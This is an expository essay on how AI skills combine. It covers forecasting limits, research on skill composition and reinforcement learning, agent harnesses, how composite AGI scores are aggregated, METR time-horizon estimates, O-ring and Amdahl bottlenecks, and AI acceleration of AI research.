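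For forecasts, we can state the limit exactly. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can find out, an event has probability $p$, and the forecaster says $q$. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, is the square of the difference between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and on average the score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

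Skill can reduce the last term, the forecaster's own error, to zero, but $p(1-p)$ remains. For an event with a 30% chance, the best possible forecast, 30%, scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 40% scores 0.22. Only new information can lower $p(1-p)$, such as an unpublished poll that moves the probability closer to 0 or 1.

Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the blog study, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people are already close to such a floor in some important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, thousands of extra skills would add very little in two of the areas that people worry about most.

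ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 its organisers reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Models had already overtaken the general public. The organisers expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to anyone, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants.

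The ForecastBench figures are over a year old, and models have improved greatly since, so they are not evidence that people are still ahead. A tie would not disprove Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either, because they would expect models to catch up and then stop. Their prediction fails only if models clearly outperform good human teams.

The scores alone don't show how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could be. Even a perfect forecaster would score about 0.08 if every question concerned an event with a 9% chance, so 0.081 could in principle be the lowest achievable score, but the limit could also be much lower. Groups of superforecasters usually do better than their individual members, so the individuals, at least, are not at the limit. A model that reads every local newspaper in every language has more information than any team, so its lowest achievable score is lower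 than theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for events that depend on accidents or on decisions nobody has yet made, since no one can read about those in advance. It is weaker where the relevant facts exist but are scattered or unnoticed. For example, before 2017 an observer who saw ophthalmologists score 50% at telling men's eyes from women's in retinal photographs could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the photographs contained no information about sex.

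## What happens when skills are combined

Working out where a photograph was taken and telling a man's retina from a woman's each take one narrow skill. The accumulation argument ends with a system whose abilities look like magic, and many of those abilities would have to come from using thousands of skills together. Researchers use the term composition for combining two or more skills on a task that requires them all. A model may have every skill a task needs and still fail to combine them.

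### More combinations than anyone could practise

A system with 1,000 skills can combine them into 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion sets of four. Practising each combination for one second would take six days for the pairs, five years for the triples and 1,300 years for the sets of four. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) therefore treats learning every composite task from scratch as infeasible. A general system has to learn basic skills on simple tasks and then learn how to combine them from a few examples.

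Combinations also widen the gap between machines and people. Someone who masters 12 skills in a working life can combine them into 66 pairs. A system with 1,000 skills has 83 times as many skills but about 7,600 times as many pairs.

Most of those pairs are surely useless, such as chick sexing and blindfold chess. But if even one pair in 10,000 were useful, the system would have 50 useful pairs. Teams of specialists could cover some of these by talking to each other. The system's advantage would be largest for pairs that no team has thought to try, and for pairs that must be combined too closely for specialists to coordinate by talking.

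### A theory of how composition grows with scale

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect larger models to combine more skills. It starts from the fact that understanding even a short passage can take several skills. In the classic example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to work out who "they" are, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations.

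The theory assumes that each passage needs a few skills drawn at random from a very long list. It also assumes that simple multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", can test whether a model has understood a passage, and that the rate of wrong answers rises and falls with the reducible loss. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that need it, and competence at a pair of skills is the success rate on passages that need both.

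If a model makes mistakes on only a small fraction $\theta$ of passages, it must be competent at most skills, because each passage needs a random set of skills and weakness in many of them would cause more mistakes. Suppose we join the passages two at a time. A double passage contains a mistake if either half does, so at most a fraction $2\theta$ of double passages contain one. Each double passage needs twice as many skills, which we can sort into random pairs, treating each pair as a single composite skill. If a larger model makes half as many mistakes, at most a fraction $\theta$ of its double passages contain one. By the same reasoning, it must be as competent at most pairs of skills as the smaller model was at most single skills.

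For Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models, increasing both parameters and data tenfold cuts the reducible loss roughly in half (a factor of about $10^{0.28}$). A model that handles single skills well now should therefore handle pairs equally well after a tenfold scale-up, sets of four after a hundredfold one, and sets of eight after a thousandfold one. These are lower bounds, so real models could do better.

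The doubling depends heavily on that exponent. With the value of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia, a model would have to be about 4,200 times as large, not ten times, to halve its reducible loss. The proof also defines combining loosely, counting two skills as a pair even if one belongs to the first half of a double passage and the other to an unrelated second half. So the theory gives little reason to think that a model can use the result of one skill in another.

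The theory implies that a model's training data cannot contain most combinations of skills. A model that handles even a tenth of all four-skill combinations from a long list must have learned to handle many it never saw in training.

### The Skill-Mix test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test. It uses 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A model gets a topic and $k$ skills, all picked at random, and has to write a few sentences on that topic that illustrate every skill. Other language models grade the answers, and people check some of the grades.

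In one example, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that combined a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. Its duellist called his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", reasoned that he must be nimble because most renowned duellists are, and said any defeat would be due to uneven ground. GPT-4 used four sentences, but fixed this when asked to check its answer. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to write an answer with four skills.

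Most models of the time struggled to combine even three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills, and most of those with six, used a mix of skills and topic that had never appeared in its training data. They based these estimates on how often the skills and topics occur in ordinary text, because OpenAI had not published the training data.

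Models can also get better at combining skills through training. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports that training on texts that combined up to three skills made models better at combining four or five, including skills that were not in the training texts.

This is good evidence that models can produce combinations they have never seen. But a sentence can contain both a metaphor and a red herring without either depending on the other. The test also specifies which skills to use, whereas someone facing a real problem has to work out which of the 499,500 pairs might help.

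### Why a combined ability can appear suddenly

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) offer a simple model of when a combined ability appears. Suppose a task needs $n$ basic abilities, and at each training step a network has a chance $p$ of learning each one that it still lacks. After $t$ steps, it has any particular ability with probability $1-(1-p)^t$. The probability that it has all of them is

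$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, a network has a 63% chance of having any one ability after 100 steps, but only a 1% chance of having all ten. The chances are 95% and 60% after 300 steps, and 99% and 94% after 500. Someone who tests only the combined task sees no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though each ability improved steadily.

The number of steps needed grows slowly with the number of abilities a task requires. The network has a 50% chance of having one ability after about 69 steps, all of 10 after 269, all of 100 after 495, and all of 1,000 after 724. If this model were realistic, a system that was close to having every basic skill would soon be able to do an enormous number of composite tasks.

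Okawa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small image generator. They trained it on pictures of circles and triangles that varied in colour and size, but left out some combinations, including small blue triangles. The network learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data but was slow to learn blue, which was rarer than red. It began to draw small blue triangles only around the fortieth pass, because until then it could not control colour well enough.

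They warn against applying these results directly to large models. The formula also assumes that the abilities are independent, that the network never forgets one, and that a network with all the abilities can automatically combine them. The last assumption failed even in their own experiments. When one value of a feature appeared in the training data only on triangles, the network drew triangles when asked to put that value on a circle. Further training on the missing cases did not fix this.

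### Can practice teach a model to combine skills?

Several teams have tested whether RL can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. Their results seem to conflict.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (ICLR 2026), found that reinforcement learning (RL) can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They invented functions that transform strings of text and made sure the model could already apply each one separately. RL then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, including in combinations it had not practised. The ability extended to chains of more than two functions, and to a different task if the model already had the basic skills for that task. The model gained none of this when they instead trained it on the same data to predict the next word.

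In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about school-competition mathematics. They based their test on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity. Exploratory problems require applying a familiar method to a harder case, compositional problems require combining two familiar methods, and transformative problems require replacing a familiar method with a different one.

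One compositional problem is to find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. The model's training included finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, but no problems that combined the two. Someone who combines these skills can factorise both polynomials and find the shared factor, $x^2+1$.

One transformative problem is to count the different words of length $n$ that can be made from three letters if each letter is available $n-1$ times. In training, the model had learned to solve such problems by checking cases one by one, which quickly becomes unmanageable. It is much easier to count all $3^n$ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter.

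Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models with about 7 billion parameters, with 1,000 problems for each experiment. The models improved greatly on some exploratory problems. In one type of logic puzzle, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 53 percentage points on puzzles harder than those in training. Practice on single skills also raised accuracy on those skills, in one case by nearly 70 points. But accuracy on problems that combined two skills usually rose by only about 6 points, and on the polynomial problems it did not rise. The best pairing gained 15 points, and most of that gain disappeared when the team replaced either skill with a similar one.

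Transformative problems were even harder, and accuracy on them often stayed at 0%. Only one setting showed a notable gain, of 10 points, and there the model still used its old method, which worked on a few simple cases. On matrix problems, the original model was right 70% of the time, and reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy by 30 points.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that RL helped a model combine skills only if its earlier training had included some combinations. They used arithmetic with 11 numbers whose names they had shuffled, so that the model could not rely on arithmetic it already knew. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, then used RL on problems that chained three to five parts. If the worked solutions included some two-part chains, RL substantially improved the model's results on the longer chains.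 If they included none, RL brought no improvement, although the model could already solve the parts.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also studied how RL changes the methods a model uses. A model trained on both forward and backward solutions chose between the two methods at random and solved 47% of a set of harder problems. After RL, it used whichever method suited the problem and solved 96%. A model trained only on forward solutions did not discover a new method through RL, and its score went from 57% to 58%. The researchers add that in other work, longer RL on hard problems does appear to produce new abilities, and that how this happens may be the most important question they leave open.

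### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in training. Sun and colleagues used RL to train their models only on single skills, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained on simple combinations of skills and tested on other combinations.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice directly. One set of models practised single operations on data structures, the arrangements in which programs store information. An example is inserting a number into a list. Another set practised sequences of operations, in which each operation starts from the result of the last. Both sets had the same number of training steps.

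Training on single operations barely improved the models' results on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences clearly improved them. The models trained on sequences also did about as well on single operations as the models trained only on those. The gap between the two groups was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merged the results. Every model could do the individual steps of these tasks almost perfectly, but the models trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the whole task.

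He and colleagues give two reasons: a sequence is correct only if every step is, and practice on separate steps may not cover situations that arise partway through a sequence. For example, someone who has practised insertions only on tidy lists may make mistakes on a list that has already been changed six times.

This does not explain Krishnamurthy and colleagues' negative result, because their model did practise composed problems during RL. They note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding but do not resolve it. One likely explanation is that Krishnamurthy and colleagues' problems had at least three parts, while Yuan and colleagues' model could begin with two functions. RL needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model made eight attempts at each problem. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of success, fewer than 1% of problems would produce a correct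 answer to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the models also differed in other ways.

| Experiment | Composed examples before RL | Practice during RL | Result on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None reported | Simple compositions | Solved new and longer ones |
| Sun and colleagues | None added | Single skills only | Usually about 6 points better |
| He and colleagues | None added | Single operations | Little or no gain on mixed sequences |
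| He and colleagues | None added | Sequences | Clear gain, including on longer sequences |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part chains | Three- to five-part chains | Substantial gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None | Three- to five-part chains | No gain |

On this reading, composition is partly a skill of its own, which a model can learn from a modest number of combinations and then apply to many others. This makes the accumulation view more plausible, because developers don't have to train each of the 166 million triples that a thousand skills can form. But a developer who trains those skills only separately can't expect the model to combine them well.

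The findings about changes of method are more relevant to the new-ability view, whose defenders expect machines to find approaches outside their training. These findings are weak evidence against that view because the models were small and their training was short. Many schoolchildren also learn to count everything and then subtract, so a model's failure to find this method shows a gap in human-level skill and reveals little about what much larger models might find.

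### Skills that work alone and fail together

Researchers can also add skills to a finished model one at a time, which makes it easier to study how the skills interact. Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar do this with invented words in *Skill Neologisms* (2026). Each word is a short list of numbers, which they train while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Putting the word in a prompt gives the model a skill.

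Some ordinary words can already help a model use a skill. Adding "XOR", the name of a common logical operation, to a prompt with examples improved models' answers more than adding a description of the operation did. Adding "XNOR", the name of a much rarer operation, did not help. Berthon and colleagues then trained words for new skills separately and reported that a model could use the words together without further training, including on the Skill-Mix benchmark.

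*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests that claim more strictly. The researchers trained six skills for changing eight-digit strings on four models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. For example, moving the first digit of 26647378 to the end gives 66473782, and swapping neighbouring digits then gives 66747328. Six other skills edited names or totals in short records. The prompt always named the skills and gave their order, so the model never had to choose them.

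When a model had to apply two skills in one call (a single run from prompt to answer), its average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%. When it applied the first skill in one call, wrote down the result and applied the second in a new call, its average accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The 88.2% average includes a skill that had failed to train properly, and would be 98.1% without it.

These results differ from Berthon and colleagues' partly because averaging hid how badly one order of the skills worked. When the team followed the earlier method on the same model, accuracy was about 13% with one order and between 44% and 90% with the other. The average of the two fell within the range that Berthon and colleagues had reported.

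The team then tried to find out what goes wrong and found that position matters a great deal. Leaving an empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its input disabled 63 of 66 trained skills. Training the skills with random material in between made them much more robust to such gaps, but in the smallest model most still failed when another trained skill followed.

After a skill was trained alongside particular partners, the typical pair reached 98% accuracy in one model and 95% in another, using a single call. The researchers then replaced each partner with another version that did the same operation and worked at least 90% of the time alone. Typical accuracy fell to 13% in one model and 0.5% in the other, because the skills had adapted to the specific numbers that represented their original partners.

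Repairing a pair by adjusting one of its skills on eight examples of the combined task improved the pair but largely destroyed that skill's ability to work alone. Training the skill on its original task as well prevented this. But in the smallest model, accuracy after repair was 90% on the pairs used in training and only 10% on pairs with an unfamiliar first skill.

Skills the model had learned in its earlier training were easier to combine. The typical new digit skill worked perfectly in one call with an old operation seen during training. Written instructions also helped the largest model combine two skills when they edited different parts of a record. So the failure is not a general inability to do two things at once. The team looked for the cause inside the models but did not find it.

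The experiment used small models with an unusual kind of added skill, and the models had to answer without reasoning in words. Most systems in use store new skills as text or code instead, so the experiment doesn't show how often skills clash in a leading model. It does show that a system with two nearly perfect skills can fail almost every time when combining them, even when the right skills are selected in the right order.

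### Agents that work in steps

Using two calls instead of one solved most of the problem, which suggests that an AI agent could avoid it by working in steps. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model do more computation and turns the output of one skill into an ordinary input for the next. The models that Abreu and colleagues trained on simulated experts' facts also did much better when they could write down the intermediate step.

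Agents usually run inside a harness, software that controls what the model sees at each step and carries out the model's instructions. Many harnesses show the model the whole history of the task, which grows longer and less like anything in its training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) study a different design, the Recursive Language Model, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. This design keeps long material in a file. The model writes a short program that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers. Each copy gets a small task of a familiar kind, even if the whole task is new.

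Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model by RL on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With a new harness, its scores on the long tasks kept up with its scores in training. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. Strategies could also transfer between subjects. For example, training the system to sort questions by topic helped it separate spam from genuine messages.

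RL on the short tasks helped less when the new tasks needed a different strategy. On eight harder tests, it raised the average score of a stronger, 27-billion-parameter model from 46.1 to only 48.5. Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model, look at separate examples from each test, suggest a way to split up the work, and build practice tasks around it. Training on these tasks raised the average to 58.5.

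They also gave the model chains of four tasks, in which it had to solve each task to receive the next. The trained model solved these tasks 97.5% of the time when given them separately. If the tasks did not interfere with each other, it should have completed about 90% of the chains ($0.975^4 \approx 0.90$), and probably more, because it had two attempts at each task. It completed 55.2%. Training it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself after solving each task raised this to 77.5%. Only suggesting this in the prompt lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

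The drop from 90% to 55% measures how much worse a model does when it carries everything in one long history. Errors also compound over long tasks even without interference between tasks, but here most of the drop came from combining the tasks.

Working in steps therefore gives a system many of the combinations that its skills allow. This favours the accumulation view, because each step uses a known skill and anyone can read how the steps fit together. But someone has to choose the steps, and in most of these experiments the researchers or a stronger model did much of that work. With 1,000 skills, a poor chooser would leave nearly all of the possible combinations unused. The intermediate results also have to be written down without losing what the next step needs. Rainbolt can't explain why some soil looks Nigerian to him, so a written note would be little help to a second skill that depended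 on exactly what he had seen.

### Attached and integrated skills

In 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt imagined an AI that is superhuman at writing very fast programs for graphics chips, and described two extremes.

At one extreme, the skill is attached to the AI, as if a narrow, fairly weak program were plugged into it. The program writes the fast code but can't draw deeply on anything else the AI knows. Engineers could separate the program and give it to people, who would get nearly the same benefit, though more slowly and less conveniently.

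At the other extreme, the skill is integrated. The AI writes fast code by combining general abilities, clever strategies that also apply elsewhere, and specialised knowledge. With a little practice, it could apply what it had learned to a very different field at least as well as a person who had mastered the same skill. Nobody could extract the skill as a small, weak program, because it depends on too much of the rest of the AI.

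Integration here means how much of what a model learned for one skill is available to all its other skills. The invented words in *When Skills Fail to Compose* are close to the low extreme, where a skill is attached to the model but its other skills can't use what was learned for it. An agent can combine attached skills by passing notes between steps, but only through those notes.

Greenblatt judged that the leading models of 2025 were much closer to the attached extreme for most of their skills, especially heavily trained ones such as competitive programming. He thought models were becoming more integrated as they became more capable, and expected them to be much closer to the integrated extreme by the time they could do virtually all human intellectual work. He thought they would probably still be somewhat less integrated than people at that point, and would make up for it with knowledge,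 speed, memory and training on vast amounts of data in parallel.

If he is right, the accumulation view describes the models of 2025 well, but the systems that replace human experts will integrate their skills, not just have a large number of them. This would not make the new-ability view true, because people also integrate their skills. But even a long list of a system's skills would be a poor guide to what the system can do with them.

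The evidence for Greenblatt's judgement is thin. He relied mainly on a general impression of how well models handle tasks outside their training, and one critic replied that nobody outside AI companies knows which tasks those are. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark had difficulty cutting a network down to a single skill, which suggests that skills share parts of a network, but skills that share parts don't necessarily share knowledge.

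Another reader doubted that people integrate their skills as much as we tend to think. Someone who excels at one subject and then learns another quickly may simply be clever and have carried nothing over from the first. These explanations are hard to separate in people, but researchers could test them with a model by keeping a copy from before it learned the first skill, training both versions on the second, and seeing whether the one with the extra skill learns faster.

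## Why gains in skill do not simply add up

How much a new skill is worth depends on the skills a system already has and on how tasks use them. If each task needs one skill, the thousandth skill may be worth as much as the first. But if a task needs a thousand skills at once, a system with only 999 of them can't do it. The accumulation argument assumes that skills add up, but most of what people hope for or fear from AI is closer to a task that needs many skills at once.

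### Sum, product and weakest part

The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence is a sum. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, score an agent (anything that acts and receives rewards) by how well it achieves goals in every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent $\pi$ gets

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward it can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. Simpler environments therefore count more, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. One that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The weights also depend on which programming language we use to describe the environments, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) warns that this choice is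 far from trivial.

When scores are added up, success on one task makes up for failure on another. Suppose half the marks on a test are for legal tasks and half for chemical ones. A lawyer and a chemist each get 50%, and so, on average, does a firm that tosses a coin to decide which of them does each task. A system that has both skills and always uses the right one gets 100%. But a drug patent needs law and chemistry in the same document, and the lawyer and the chemist would each fail at it alone, so adding up scores across tasks doesn't show how skills combine within one.

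Gains in skill often multiply within a task. If a job has $n$ parts that must all go right, and part $i$ goes right with probability $q_i$ regardless of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$. In other jobs, only the weakest part matters. A convoy travels at the speed of its slowest ship, so a better engine in any other ship doesn't make the convoy faster. The slowest ship is a bottleneck, a component that limits the whole so much that improving the others helps little.

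### One model's score under different rules

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence, defined as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience.

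Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but could not store memories would have a kind of amnesia, which would severely limit what it could do. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to weighting the abilities equally, because a complete lack of memory lowers a system's score by only ten points.

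Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed replacing the average with a family of averages that punish gaps more or less severely. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, they are

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. When $p$ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati also averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 to get a single number.

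The table applies these rules to the ten scores. The last column gives estimates for a case Fourati simulated, in which GPT-5's memory storage rises from 0% to 30%.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% | About 55% |
| Average over $p$ from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% | About 55% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 30% |

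(Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the original.) A single zero makes a product zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean should strictly be 0%. It is 16% only because Fourati counts a zero as a millionth of full marks. Counting it as a thousandth would give 31%, so the exact figure means little. A more informative result is that fixing the gap adds 3 points to the average and about 39 to the geometric mean.

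The right rule for combining scores on separate abilities depends on how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how engineers work around a model's lack of lasting memory by putting everything it needs, such as all the code for a program, into one very long prompt. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But the workaround is useful, so a model that scores zero on one ability need not score zero overall. People compensate too. Leonhard Euler produced a large share of his mathematics after going almost completely blind, yet he would have scored near zero on a measure that included vision and rated him by his weakest ability.

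### When every step has to work

Long tasks are the clearest case of multiplication. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one mistake ruins the whole task, then the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of getting each step right.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
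| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

The last column comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model completes each step with probability $p$, the longest task it can complete with probability $s$ is about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. To double that length, the model has to halve its error rate. Each halving raises the score on a single-step test by less than the one before, so short tests can make progress seem to be slowing down when models are rapidly becoming able to do longer tasks.

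One extra skill can greatly improve a system's chance of completing a long task. If a system that gets 98% of steps right learns to catch and fix 95% of its mistakes, its error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 95%. Checking its work is only one skill, but it makes all the system's other skills more valuable in a long task.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

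The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were just as prone to this. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in one go, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. If every step were equally reliable, those lengths would mean 99.97% and 99.84% accuracy per step, a difference that few short tests would detect.

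A step can also become harder just because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open models the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer version of a task. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task had twice as many steps overall. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Multiplying reliabilities measured on short tasks may therefore overestimate success on long ones.

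### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. Under that assumption, an AI agent has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour ones. Its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio fairly close to the predicted third.

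Ord has since changed his mind. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a more flexible curve fits the data better:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the scale. If $k$ is 1, the chance of failing in each minute is constant, and if $k$ is below 1, that chance falls as the task goes on. Estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. So if a person and a model had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones.

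The choice of curve greatly affects estimates of high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a $k$ of 0.6 gives 37 seconds. The curve METR uses fits about as well as the flexible curve, but Ord estimates that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR does not report 99% horizons because, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Zhao adds that such curves cannot show whether failure becomes less likely during any particular task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same shape.

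The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for an Anthropic model released two and a half months earlier. But the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the 80% horizon was only about an hour. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in length also aren't equally hard. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

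METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. We would expect models to lead the index and still fall short of an employee if the part of a job they do worst limits how well they do the whole job. However, a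 pass-or-fail standard doesn't show how close the models came.

### O-rings and Amdahl's law

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production, making something takes many tasks, and the value of the result is proportional to the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart soon after launch in January 1986.

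Suppose a job succeeds only if all ten of its tasks succeed, and one task improves from 90% reliability to 100%. If the other nine are 90% reliable, the success rate of the whole job rises from 35% to 39%. If they are 99% reliable, it rises from 82% to 91%. The same improvement therefore adds more than twice as much to the success rate of a firm that is already good at the other tasks. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, and why small differences in skill can lead to large differences in income between countries. For the accumulation view, this implies that a system with few weaknesses gains the most from each further improvement.

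The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a related argument about time in 1967. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If AI did 90% of a project instantly, the project would go ten times as fast, and no further improvement in that 90% would help. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the project's overall speed as a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. The law therefore belongs to the same family as Fourati's measures, with $p = -1$.

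But the remaining work can change. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that people freed from the automated tasks can spend more time on the remaining ones and do them better. A team can also change its methods so that it needs less of the slow work.

### Do bottlenecks slow AI research?

Forecasts of very rapid progress often rely on AI speeding up its own development, so they depend heavily on how much the remaining bottlenecks limit that speedup. According to Newsroom America, METR found in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily assess the evidence because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. If the estimate is right and Amdahl's law describes the work,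 AI must have sped up activities that used to take at least half of the total time.

Experiments on single tasks can't show how fast a whole laboratory works. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If half of all research were like this and the other half did not change, switching to Fable 5 would make research overall only about 1.3 times as fast. METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's later Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

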